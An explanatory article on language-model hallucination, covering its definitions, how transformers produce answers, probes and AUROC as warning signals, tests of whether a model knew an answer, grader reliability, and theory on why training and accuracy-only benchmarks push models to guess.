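# How to explain why a language model hallucinates, and which internal signals warn of it

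## What hallucinations are and how a language model produces text

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Its sentences are fluent whether or not they are true. Researchers call a fluent statement a *hallucination* when it is false or when the text given to the model does not support it. They want to explain hallucinations by tracing them to their causes, and to detect them, ideally from numbers the model already computes as it writes.

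In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a chat model with about 600 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author. The prompt asked for the day and month only if the model knew them. In three attempts, the model answered 03-07, 15-06 and 01-01. All three were wrong, since Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

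The wrong date could have several causes. The training text may mention the date rarely, wrongly or never. The model may have given the right date a reasonable probability but picked another by chance, since chatbots usually choose their words partly at random. Or the date may be stored in the model's parameters, but the internal computation that should have retrieved it failed. *What are Models Thinking about?* (Wang, Liu et al., 2025) divides the causes a little differently, into bad data, limits of the training process and randomness during generation. These explanations can all apply to the same answer.

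The three different dates show that chance helped determine which wrong date appeared. They don't show whether the model could ever have given the right one. A model with no information about the date would also give different answers like these, and without the randomness it would repeat one wrong date.

### Two kinds of hallucination and a disputed word

The birthday is a *factual hallucination*, a false statement about the world. A *contextual hallucination* is a statement that a document given to the model does not support, whether or not it is true. Suppose a user pastes in a biography of Kalai that mentions no birthday and asks for a summary. If the model adds the correct autumn date, the summary is accurate but contains a contextual hallucination. If the biography instead gives a wrong date and the model repeats it, the summary is false but faithful to its source.

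The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) calls roughly the same pair "factuality" and "faithfulness" hallucinations. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, describe how the meanings of "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" have changed. In a 2023 survey by Ji and colleagues, an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source document, and an extrinsic one can't be verified from that document. In 2025, Bang and colleagues redefined intrinsic as unsupported by the information supplied with the question, and extrinsic as unsupported by what the model should have encountered in training. For example, the correct date added to the summary is extrinsic under the older definition and intrinsic under the newer one.

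Even in its newer sense, "extrinsic" does not mean quite the same as "factual". If a model repeats a popular error from its training text, the statement is false but well supported by that text. Two detectors tested under the two definitions therefore detect somewhat different things, even if both are described as detecting hallucination.

The term "hallucination" has critics, several of them in medicine. In psychiatry, a hallucination is a sensory experience without an external stimulus, and a language model has no senses. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, prefer *confabulation*, the psychiatric term for made-up details that the speaker does not recognise as wrong. Vannacci (2026), in *Borrowing Carefully*, also objects that "hallucination" implies an error of perception. The US standards institute, NIST, uses "confabulation" in its *Artificial Intelligence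 Risk Management Framework* (2024), which lists it among the risks of generative AI and defines it to include both false content and output that departs from the input. Smith and colleagues concede that more people understand "hallucination", and "confabulation" is also a metaphor. *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* argues that human and machine confabulation are alike only in outward behaviour, such as filling gaps and keeping a story coherent, because the underlying mechanisms are different.

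"Confabulation" also has a narrower technical sense. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen et al., 2024) reserves the term for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. In the paper's example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes correctly answers KRAS G12C and sometimes incorrectly answers KRAS G12D. Kalai's three birthdays are also confabulations in this sense. A method built to detect such confabulations will miss a common misconception that the model repeats every time, because that answer is not arbitrary.

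### From the question to a date

A language model first splits the prompt into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. A rare surname may take several tokens. The model looks up a fixed list of numbers, called an *embedding*, for each token. The lists then pass through a stack of layers (GPT-3, from 2020, has 96), each of which updates every token's list. A token's list at a given layer is its *hidden state* at that layer.

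Two kinds of component update the hidden state. *Attention heads* can read every position up to the current one, and they move information from earlier tokens to the current token. *MLP sublayers* read and transform only the current token's hidden state (*Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, 2025). Each MLP sublayer contains thousands of units called neurons. In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) compare what neurons do to looking things up in a memory. Each neuron responds to some pattern in the hidden state and adds its own fixed list of numbers, scaled by the strength of its response, to the output.

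The model generates its answer from the hidden state at the last position of the prompt (Laubrock, 2026, *Represented but misread*), and information from earlier positions can get there only through attention. So for the birthday question, recall could fail in at least two places. The MLP sublayers that process the name may never supply a date, or they may supply one that the attention heads fail to carry to the last position.

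Heads and MLP sublayers add to the hidden state rather than overwriting it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total the *residual stream*. At any layer, it is the original embedding plus everything that earlier layers have added. The paper describes it as a communication channel because it does no processing itself and all the layers read from it and write to it. In large models it can have tens of thousands of dimensions, so different components can write along different directions without much interference. Researchers call a direction a *feature* when it corresponds to something recognisable, such as a familiar name.

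After the last layer, the model multiplies the final hidden state by a matrix that turns it into one raw score, or *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. Leaving aside a rescaling step,

$$\text{logits} = \Big(x + \sum_{h} a_h + \sum_{l} m_l\Big)\,W_U$$

Here $x$ is the embedding of the last token, $a_h$ is what attention head $h$ added at that position, $m_l$ is what the MLP sublayer in layer $l$ added, and $W_U$ is the matrix. The brackets contain a sum, so a researcher can multiply each term by $W_U$ separately to see how much each component raised or lowered the logit of a token such as "03". This split counts only direct contributions. If an early head changes the input to later layers, the resulting change in the logit counts as the later layers' contribution.

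A formula called softmax turns the logits $z$ into probabilities, $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. As an invented example, suppose the answer can start with only four tokens. "03" has a logit of 2.0, "15" and "01" have 1.5 each, and "I", which would begin "I don't know", has 0.5. The probabilities are then 41%, 25%, 25% and 9%.

*Decoding* is the procedure that picks one token from these probabilities. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, which here is "03". Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, which a setting called temperature can sharpen or flatten. Sampled answers here would vary between attempts, much as DeepSeek-V3's did, and about one attempt in eleven would begin an *abstention*, a response that declines to answer. If the first token of the true date had a probability of 10%, sampling would sometimes pick it, but greedy decoding never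 would. The chosen token is then added to the prompt and the whole computation runs again for the next one, with no step that compares the finished date with a source.

Each stage produces numbers that a detector could use. Wang and colleagues, for instance, derived their warning signals from recorded attention weights, hidden states and logits.

### Base models and chat models

Developers train a language model in two main phases. The first, *pre-training*, adjusts the model's parameters so that it gets better at predicting the next token across an enormous body of text. The result is a *base model*, which continues whatever text it receives and has no particular tendency to answer questions. Developers then turn it into a *chat model* by *fine-tuning*, further training on a smaller, more selective set of material. Usually the model first learns to imitate example dialogues. Developers then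 train it towards answers that people or other models prefer, and often reward it for answers that pass a program's checks.

Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) document one such training sequence in full in *Olmo 3*. They pre-trained their base models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then on 100 billion tokens of selected material such as mathematics, code and question answering. Finally, they used another 50 or 100 billion tokens to train the models to handle long documents. From these base models they made Instruct versions, which answer directly, and Think versions, which write out their reasoning first. They also released the training data and the intermediate versions. An open-weight release usually includes only the final parameters, so outsiders can inspect the model's computation but cannot check whether a particular person's birthday was in its training text.

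An influential view holds that a model learns nearly all its facts in pre-training, and that fine-tuning mostly changes format and style. Even if that is right, fine-tuning can change how the model uses those facts. Laubrock compared six open-weight base models with their fine-tuned versions on statements with and without a negation. In every model, a small classifier could determine almost perfectly from the hidden states whether a statement was true. Several base models did not use this information in their answers, and fine-tuning corrected those answers. When the models judged whether a person or an AI had written a German text, fine-tuning made their answers worse on average, although the hidden states separated the two kinds of text well. A warning signal found in a base model therefore needs to be tested again in the chat model that people use.

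### What a warning signal can establish

The small classifier in Laubrock's study is a *probe*, the simplest tool for turning hidden states into a warning. A typical probe takes the hidden state at one layer and one token, multiplies each number in it by a weight, adds up the products and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. Researchers set the weights using answers they have already labelled true or false, and they leave the language model unchanged. If the probe works, a high score means the answer is probably false.

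Researchers usually measure how well a hallucination detector works by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that the detector gives a random hallucination a higher score than a random correct statement. Suppose three hallucinations score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three correct statements score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. There are nine ways to pair a hallucination with a correct statement, and the detector ranks eight of them correctly. Its one mistake is scoring a hallucination at 0.4 and a correct statement at 0.6. The AUROC is therefore 8/9, or about 0.89. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

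An AUROC below 0.5 means that the score tends to rank cases in the wrong order. When Laubrock had GPT-5.4-mini rate its confidence that chat messages came from an AI, the ratings had an AUROC between 0.20 and 0.34, depending on the prompt.

AUROC depends only on the ranking, so when hallucinations are rare, it can be high even if most flagged statements are correct. If there were 100 copies of each correct statement in the six-score example above, the AUROC would still be 0.89. But a user who flagged everything above 0.35 would flag 100 correct statements along with the three hallucinations.

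Suppose a probe scores 0.89 on questions about birthdays. Its builders might claim that the signal predicts hallucinations, that the signal or the component behind it causes them, or that the model "knows" it is wrong. Papers and headlines often switch from one of these claims to another, but each needs its own evidence.

Testing whether a signal predicts hallucinations requires held-out data, meaning questions not used to build the detector, preferably including some from a different source. Performance often drops on such data. Farquhar and colleagues trained a probe on the final hidden state to predict whether an answer was correct, using Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral chat models. It did worse when the test questions came from a different dataset from its training questions. Wang and colleagues found that hallucinated news summaries were associated with less attention to earlier text, but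 on HaluEval, a set of factual questions, the measure's values overlapped for true and false answers. Agnimo and colleagues tested 46 uncertainty scores on four datasets and three older open-weight models, and found that the link to hallucination varied widely and was often weak. A claim that a signal "predicts hallucinations" is therefore hard to interpret unless it specifies the model and dataset.

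To show that something causes a model's answer, researchers need an *intervention*, which means changing one thing, holding the rest fixed, and seeing whether the answer changes. The simplest interventions change the prompt. Ferrando and colleagues describe deleting a token and measuring how much the probability of the answer changes. Researchers can also intervene inside the model by adding a chosen direction to the hidden states (*steering*) or by replacing hidden states from one run with those from another. Laubrock replaced hidden states between versions of the same model to find the positions in the prompt where fine-tuning had changed the judgment.

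A signal that predicts errors well can still fail such a test. A probe on birthday questions may respond to the rarity of the name, since models make more mistakes about obscure people, and removing that signal might not change the wrong date. Conversely, a component that pushes the model to give a date whenever the question asks for one would help cause Kalai's false birthday, but it would be useless as a detector because it would be just as active when the date was right.

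The claim that the model "knows" is the hardest to support, because it requires showing a link between the signal and what the model can recall. If a probe flags 03-07 as false, the hidden state may contain the true autumn date, or it may only reflect that no date stood out. In the first case, rewording the question or sampling repeatedly should produce the true date more often than chance. In the second, the model has something like a marker that it lacks the answer, which is useful for abstaining, but there is no better answer to retrieve.

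## Finding out whether the model knew the answer

The explanation for a wrong date such as 03-07 depends on whether the model has the right one stored. If it does, something went wrong between storage and output. Otherwise, we need to explain why the model gave a date instead of abstaining. So the first step is to test whether the model can give the right answer under ordinary conditions.

DeepSeek-V3's three wrong birthdays are too few to show whether it knew the answer. A model that gave the right date 30% of the time would still give three wrong dates in a row about a third of the time (0.7³ ≈ 0.34).

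### Asking the same question many times

Researchers usually test whether a model knew an answer by asking it the question repeatedly with sampling on, preferably in several wordings, and grading each response against a reference answer. They then sort the questions by how often the model was right.

Suppose we ask a model three questions from *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024), 10 times each: who founded Science of Mind (Ernest Holmes), what the capital of Toledo District is (Punta Gorda, in Belize) and where Benedict is located (Hubbard County, in Minnesota). It answers the first correctly all 10 times, the second 4 times and the third never.

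Ten out of ten means the model readily produces "Ernest Holmes" under this prompt. If its true success rate were below 74%, a perfect score would occur less than 5% of the time. But the model might fail under another prompt. On a question with few plausible answers, such as the language of a French novel, a default guess could also be right every time.

Four correct answers out of ten is too many for guessing among all the world's towns, so the model must have some association between the district and Punta Gorda. On a yes/no question, the same score would be consistent with guessing. The other six answers may be wrong because sampling picked a less likely town, or because some wordings always work and others never do. Counting the correct answers separately for each wording would show whether the wording matters in this way. Ten answers also give only a rough estimate of the success rate,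 with a 95% confidence interval from 12% to 74%.

Zero correct answers out of ten is the easiest result to over-interpret. A model with a 10% chance of success on each attempt would still score zero about 35% of the time. The question may also be ambiguous. Several US states have a place called Benedict, so "Kansas" would be true of a different one. "Minnesota" would be correct but wouldn't match the expected answer, "Hubbard County". The model may also have learned a false answer, which it will tend to repeat.

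Gekhman and colleagues asked PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, each question using ten prompts, with four randomly chosen worked examples in every prompt. They took one greedy answer and 16 sampled answers per prompt, and sorted the questions into four categories.

| Category | Greedy answers | Sampled answers | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | always right | any result | 24% |
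| MaybeKnown | sometimes right | any result | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | never right | sometimes right | 17% |
| Unknown | never right | never right | 36% |

The categories predicted accuracy to some extent. After the researchers fine-tuned the model on a natural mix of questions, it correctly answered 98% of the HighlyKnown test questions, 68% of the MaybeKnown, 14% of the WeaklyKnown and 2% of the Unknown. WeaklyKnown is the most doubtful label. One of its examples asks for Scott McGrew's occupation, and the sampled answers include "musician" and the correct "journalist". A model that was only guessing common occupations would also eventually produce "journalist".

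The shares depend on the model, the questions and the prompts. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) uses the same categories and reports 46.6% HighlyKnown and only 15.8% Unknown.

### Ignorance and error despite knowledge

In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) separated two kinds of hallucination by collecting six answers to each question from Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. The questions came from TriviaQA (trivia) and Natural Questions (real Google searches). If all six answers were wrong, they attributed the failure to ignorance (HK−). If all six were right, they asked again with a changed prompt and counted a wrong answer as an error despite knowledge (HK+).

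Models made such errors on 4% to 14% of the questions they had answered correctly six times, even when the new prompt contained no false information. The range rose to 11% to 24% when the prompt included wrong answers to other questions. Llama first gave the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, then switched to the Arctic fox under a prompt that asked for truthful and accurate responses. That prompt also had one worked example instead of three, so the instruction may not have caused the switch.

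These percentages are shares of the questions a model could answer, so they don't give the share of all errors. *HACK*, a follow-up by Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), reports the underlying counts. Llama answered 15,829 TriviaQA questions correctly all six times and never answered 7,356 correctly. At the 5.3% error rate for the truthfulness prompts, the first group would produce about 840 errors despite knowledge. By this test, roughly nine in ten errors came from ignorance, leaving aside the few questions with mixed results.

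Errors despite knowledge have proved easier to correct than errors from ignorance. In the 2024 study, adding an instruction to be factual fixed between 9% and 51% of errors despite knowledge, but at most 3.2% of those from ignorance. Part of that contrast comes from the selection, because the first group consists of questions that the model had already answered correctly under another prompt. *HACK* instead used steering, which adds no outside information, and corrected 13% to 21% of TriviaQA errors despite knowledge and 5% to 7% of those from ignorance. This difference supports the view that the two labels pick out different things inside the model, though steering left most errors in both groups uncorrected. The model also made some errors despite knowledge with high confidence, so detectors based on uncertainty, such as semantic entropy, can miss them.

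The balance looks very different in larger models under a more generous test of storage. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, collecting eight answers from each model to every question. It counted a fact as *encoded* if the model usually supplied it when given the Wikipedia text before it. It counted a fact as *known* only if the model usually answered each of four questions correctly. These asked about the fact in both directions, with two wordings for each. For example, one question might ask where Oasis played their first gig, and the reverse question would ask which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

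GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but without a reasoning step such models failed to recall 26% to 34%. The definitions widen this gap, because a fact counts as encoded if the model succeeds on either of two tasks, while failing any one of four questions counts against recall. Still, obscure facts were harder to recall even when the model had encoded them, whereas wording made no significant difference. Gemini-3-Pro recalled 85% of its encoded facts from the most visited fifth of the pages and 63% from the least visited fifth.

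Reasoning before answering also helped much more when the model had encoded the fact. In models trained to reason, it recovered 40% to 65% of the encoded facts they had failed to recall directly, compared with 5% to 20% of the facts they had not encoded. So for large models, a wrong answer to a plain question is weak evidence that the model hasn't encoded the fact, at least for facts in Wikipedia.

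### Answers that the model ranks first but never writes

All these tests depend on what the model writes. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, tested whether the hidden states contain more. They used about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, because such answers are hard to guess. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers from Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B or Gemma-2-9B, plus one greedy answer, and added the reference answer if the model had not produced it. They then scored every candidate and measured knowledge as

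$$K = \frac{\text{right–wrong pairs in which the right answer scores higher}}{\text{all right–wrong pairs}}$$

This is much like an AUROC calculated within a single question. The *external* scores came from the model's token probabilities, either for writing the candidate answer (with or without an adjustment for length) or for calling it correct when asked. The *internal* score came from a probe on the hidden states. Here are Gemma's scores for the question of which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus whose model number is also the name of a BMW engine.

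| Candidate | Right? | Probability of writing it | Probability of calling it correct | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | ≈0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | ≈0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | no | ≈0 | ≈0 | 0.002 |
| **Pairs in the right order** | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

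Across the three models, $K$ was on average 40% higher with the probe than with the best external score. The gap was 57% for Gemma but 14% for Llama. *Inside-Out* calls this gap *hidden knowledge*.

In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had not written it once in 1,000 attempts. The figure was 7.2% under a stricter count, which included only questions where no correct answer had appeared in any wording and the reference answer's probability was below 1%. A model that never writes the correct answer in 1,000 attempts can therefore still contain usable information about it.

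How much this amounts to "knowing" is debatable. The researchers trained the probe on right and wrong answers to the same questions and kept the test facts out of its training data, so it could not succeed just by recognising unfamiliar questions. But the probe only has to score the right answer above the wrong answers that the model happened to sample. It might do that partly by judging general plausibility, for instance by preferring a spouse whose name suits the person's nationality.

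The information is also hard to use without already having the answer. Greedy decoding answered 21.2% of questions correctly. Choosing the answer the probe scored highest among 1,000 samples from the model raised this to 23.7%, and adding the reference answer to the candidates raised it to 32.0%.

### How reliable the grades are

Every number so far depends on how the answers were graded. The simplest grader is *exact match*, which accepts an answer only if it has the same words as the reference. *Inside-Out* checked this grader by hand and estimated that it found only 19% to 40% of the correct answers, depending on the type of question. Its overall accuracy was still above 98%, because wrong answers outnumbered right ones by about 60 to 1. This also helps explain why a check for *HACK* looked reassuring, with only one correct answer among 40 that exact match had marked as hallucinations.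 A grader can make few mistakes overall and still mark many of the model's correct answers as wrong, which makes the model seem to know less than it does.

A second language model can judge the answers and accept paraphrases. The judge in *Inside-Out*, Qwen2.5 14B, accepted nearly all the correct answers, and between 91% and 100% of the answers it accepted were right. It followed a step-by-step prompt written for each type of question, after simpler prompts had done poorly. Calderon and colleagues found that graders based on Gemini-2.5-Pro and GPT-5 agreed 98.2% of the time, although both graders could be wrong when they agree.

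Many detector studies have graded answers with ROUGE, a measure of word overlap that penalises correct answers for being long. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compares ROUGE with a GPT-4o-mini judge on 200 Mistral answers that three people had also graded. People agreed with 40% of ROUGE's hallucination labels and 74% of the judge's. The sample deliberately included many answers to which ROUGE and the judge gave different labels, so both would do better on ordinary answers.

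The choice of grader can change how good a detector appears. On Natural Questions, perplexity (a measure of how little probability the model assigned to its own words) had an AUROC of 0.85 for Mistral with ROUGE labels and 0.58 with the judge's labels. For Llama on TriviaQA, switching to the judge's better labels raised perplexity's AUROC from 0.73 to 0.79.

A long answer has no single reference answer to check it against. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web and label whether each name, date or citation was hallucinated. Its labels agreed with a human's on 84% of 50 cases. It caught 80.6% of errors planted in passages but also flagged 15.8% of the unchanged items. At those rates, if one item in ten were false, nearly two thirds of its flags would be wrong. Items were also labelled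 as hallucinated when the search found too little information, so true facts about obscure subjects are more likely to be mislabelled.

Human labels and reference answers also contain errors. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) cleaned up a popular set of factual questions. They dropped 101 of 1,218 because the question was ambiguous or its sources conflicted, then another 44 because their numerical answers didn't agree. They had already favoured questions that leading models got wrong, which probably raised the share of faulty ones. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), two model judges agreed with each other but not with the human label in about 9% of examples.

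### The cost of dropping mixed cases

To get clean labels, many researchers keep only the questions that a model always or never answers correctly. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) sampled ten answers per question and kept 1,000 questions with ten right answers and 1,000 with ten wrong ones, so that the randomness of sampling wouldn't interfere with their search for neurons linked to hallucination. This rule would exclude the Toledo District question, which had four right answers.

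The share of questions with mixed results depends on how varied the prompts are. *HACK* took six answers from one prompt format and found mixed results on only 3% to 5% of questions. The 2024 study by Gekhman and colleagues took 170 answers from ten prompts, and 40% of its questions were MaybeKnown or WeaklyKnown. The question sets also differed, but a small mixed group may partly reflect too little variation in the prompts.

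The lost questions, which the model answers correctly on some attempts and wrongly on others, are especially useful for finding out what a detector responds to. When every right answer comes from an easy question and every wrong one from a hard question, a probe can separate them by detecting how hard the question is. Difficulty can't explain the difference between right and wrong answers to the same question. A warning is also easiest to act on for these questions, since another attempt may well produce the right answer.

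Testing on unfiltered answers reduces one of these problems. Gao and colleagues did this with one sampled answer per question, and their detectors correctly classified 70% to 84% of TriviaQA answers across six models. Their test sets still contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers, unlike the answers a model gives in ordinary use.

Strict filtering doesn't guarantee accurate labels either. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the work on two 4-billion-parameter models and also excluded every question that a model answered correctly one to nine times out of ten. But they graded refusals as incorrect, so a question that the model declined to answer all ten times would be labelled "hallucinated". Gao and colleagues had left such questions out.

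## Why training leads models to guess

If repeated questioning suggests that a model never learned the right date, we still need to explain why it didn't abstain. Pre-training rewards a model for matching the statistics of its training text, and Kalai and colleagues prove that this pushes the model towards producing false statements, even if every sentence in the text is true. They argue that later training could teach the model to abstain, but developers compare their models on tests that give no credit for "I don't know". The proof builds on *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, a 2024 paper by Kalai and Vempala that left out prompts and abstentions.

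### From judging statements to writing them

Kalai and colleagues prove that a calibrated language model must generate falsehoods if it is bad at telling them from true texts. Their proof uses the model as a classifier, which decides whether a text is valid by checking how much probability the model gives it. The classifier is given one text at a time. Half of the texts are true ones drawn from the training distribution, and half are plausible falsehoods picked at random.

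Let $V$ be the set of valid texts and $E$ the set of plausible false ones. The judge accepts a text if the model would write it with a probability above $1/|E|$. If the training text contains no falsehoods, then for any model

$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{judge}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here $\text{err}$ is the probability that the model writes a false text, and $\text{err}_{\text{judge}}$ is the share of texts that the judge gets wrong. The last term, $\delta$, measures calibration as the difference between the share of the model's own texts that the judge would accept and the share of training texts it would accept.

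The factor of 2 comes from the false texts that the judge wrongly accepts. Each one makes up $1/(2|E|)$ of the judging test, because the $|E|$ false texts split half the test equally. The model writes each one with a probability above $1/|E|$, which is more than twice its share of the test.

Now suppose the judge wrongly rejects true texts that make up 30% of the training text. These mistakes add 15 percentage points to its error rate. If $\delta$ is zero, the model also writes rejected texts 30% of the time. Little of this output can be true, because at most $|V|$ of the rejected texts are true and the model writes each with a probability of at most $1/|E|$. True texts therefore make up at most $|V|/|E|$ of everything the model writes within that 30%, and the rest of the 30% is false.

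A single unknown birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones. A model with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects every date. It classifies all the false dates correctly but misclassifies the true one, for an error rate of one half. No date passes the threshold, so $\delta$ is zero. The formula gives a minimum error of 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, and the model's actual chance of writing a wrong date is 364/365, also 99.7%.

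A model that always writes "I don't know" makes no errors, but if the training text gives the date, the model never matches it. The judge would accept all of the model's texts and none of the training texts, so $\delta$ is 1 and the minimum falls below zero. The theorem therefore allows a model that never hallucinates, but on facts like these such a model must be badly calibrated.

Pre-training tends to reduce that kind of miscalibration. Its objective, cross-entropy, penalises the model for giving low probability to the text that comes next. If the model put too much or too little total probability on the texts above the threshold, scaling all their probabilities by the same factor would reduce the penalty. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), which updates the argument, shows that $\delta$ is exactly the rate at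 which this scaling would change the penalty. Training should therefore shrink $\delta$ in any model flexible enough to make the adjustment. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions fit this account, since the base model was well calibrated and reinforcement learning made it less so.

The theorem treats a text with one false claim as wholly false. The version with prompts also assumes that the training text contains questions, with answers, in the same proportions as users ask them. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic, but they expect real conditions to produce more errors. The formula also gives no useful bound for yes/no questions, because with only one wrong answer, $|V|/|E|$ is at least 1 and cancels the rest. Kalai and colleagues prove a separate bound for multiple-choice questions without an option to abstain.

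### Facts that appear once

Birthdays are *arbitrary facts*, meaning no pattern connects them. Knowing a thousand people's birthdays doesn't help predict the next person's. If someone's birthday is missing from the training text, the judge can do no better on it than in the example above, and a calibrated model will nearly always get it wrong. The model's overall error rate is therefore at least roughly the share of questions about people whose birthdays are missing from the training text.

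A method from Alan Turing estimates that share from the training text itself. Suppose a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, and 20 of them belong to species recorded only once. The chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is then about 20%. In the same way, the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once, the *singleton rate* $\text{sr}$, estimates how often a new question will concern a fact that never appeared. With $N$ training examples, Kalai and colleagues prove that, with at least 99% probability,

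$$\text{err} \ge \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

where $|E_c|$ is the number of wrong answers to question $c$, which is 364 for birthdays.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* summarises the result by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear once, a base model should hallucinate on at least 20% of them, but this leaves out the theorem's correction terms. With perfect calibration and $N$ = 100 million training examples, the minimum is 0.200 − 0.005 − 0.015, or 18%. With one million examples, the third term grows to 0.118 and the minimum falls below 8%. With ten thousand, there is no positive minimum. The second half of the theorem gives a calibrated algorithm that errs only about 20% of the time when $N$ is large, so 20% is close to the best a calibrated model could do.

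The rate is an average over questions, weighted by how often each comes up in the training text, so someone who asks mainly about obscure people should expect more errors. National capitals appear so often that their singleton rate is about zero. The theorem therefore predicts nothing about them, but models rarely get capitals wrong.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by controlling how often each fact appeared. They trained very simple models, which predict each item only from the one before it, on 10,000 film records listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. As the share of facts seen once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose almost in a straight line from about 0% to about 50%. The theorem allows the share of false records to be lower than the share of facts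 seen once because calibration also got worse. The exact numbers changed with the model and data, so Miao and Kearns treat the theorem as a guide to the direction of the effect.

Miao and Kearns also fine-tuned larger language models on biographies and repeated a small part of the training data, sometimes only 5%. The repetition made the models overconfident about well-learned facts, and this deliberate miscalibration cut hallucinations by up to 40% without reducing accuracy. The reduction was statistically significant in six of the eight configurations. Because they changed the training data themselves, this is evidence that how often facts appear in the training data affects hallucination and isn't merely associated with it.

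Frequency doesn't explain every error. Authors and publishers mention their works in many places, so few titles should appear only once in the training text, yet models have often invented references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that models represent titles poorly, storing them less reliably than a database would. In their clearest example of poor representation, they asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, and it answered 2 or 3. The model reads the word as tokens such as "D", "EEP" and "SEE", not as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that reasons before answering, spelled the word out and counted one D. Training text also contains popular misconceptions, which a model can learn accurately and repeat.

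### What happens as a model learns facts

The singleton theorem concerns how often a model is wrong, and a model could be wrong without being confident. If a model has no information about Kalai's birthday, it could give every date about the same low probability. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) found in *How do language models learn facts?* that a small model stopped doing this once it began to learn about individuals.

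In one experiment, researchers trained an eight-layer model with 44 million parameters on invented biographies. Each person had a birth date, birthplace, university, subject, employer and home city. The model first learned which values were common overall, such as the most frequent cities. Its performance then stayed flat for a period that grew almost in proportion to the number of people. It learned who was born where only after this plateau.

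During the flat period, the model was forming the attention patterns it needed for recall. Zucchet and colleagues tested this by training a new model with attention patterns copied from a trained one, and the flat period disappeared. The flat period was shorter when some people appeared more often than others, but the model then took longer to learn about the rare ones.

They also tested the model on people who were not in the training text. As soon as it learned facts about the people in the text, it began making confident wrong predictions about the others. A likely reason is that the text covered a fixed set of people, so training did not penalise overconfidence about anyone else. The model was still less confident, on average, about people outside the text than about those in it. A detector might be able to use that difference, at least for people as unfamiliar as these.

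When Zucchet and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on new people, its recall of the people it already knew collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing in old biographies helped it recover but didn't prevent the initial drop. The attention patterns hardly changed, and a toy network without attention showed the same collapse, which suggests that the new facts overwrote old ones stored in the MLP sublayers.

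Gekhman and colleagues studied the same problem in a Google base model in 2024, using the categories of known and unknown questions described earlier. According to Kalai and colleagues' summary, fine-tuning on new information could at first reduce hallucinations, which later increased. Overwriting could explain the increase but not the early improvement, which did not occur in the small model.

### Grading that rewards guessing

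Base models learn to imitate text whose writers rarely admit ignorance, but chat models receive further training that could change this. According to Kalai and colleagues, the tests developers use to measure progress work against that change. When a test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. For example, suppose such a test asks for 365 birthdays that a model doesn't know. A model that always abstains scores zero, while one that gives random dates will, on average, score one point and make 364 false statements.

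Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests and found that nine were graded this way. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model rate each response from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, "I don't know" could score 3 or 4, while a fair answer containing hallucinations could score 5 or 6.

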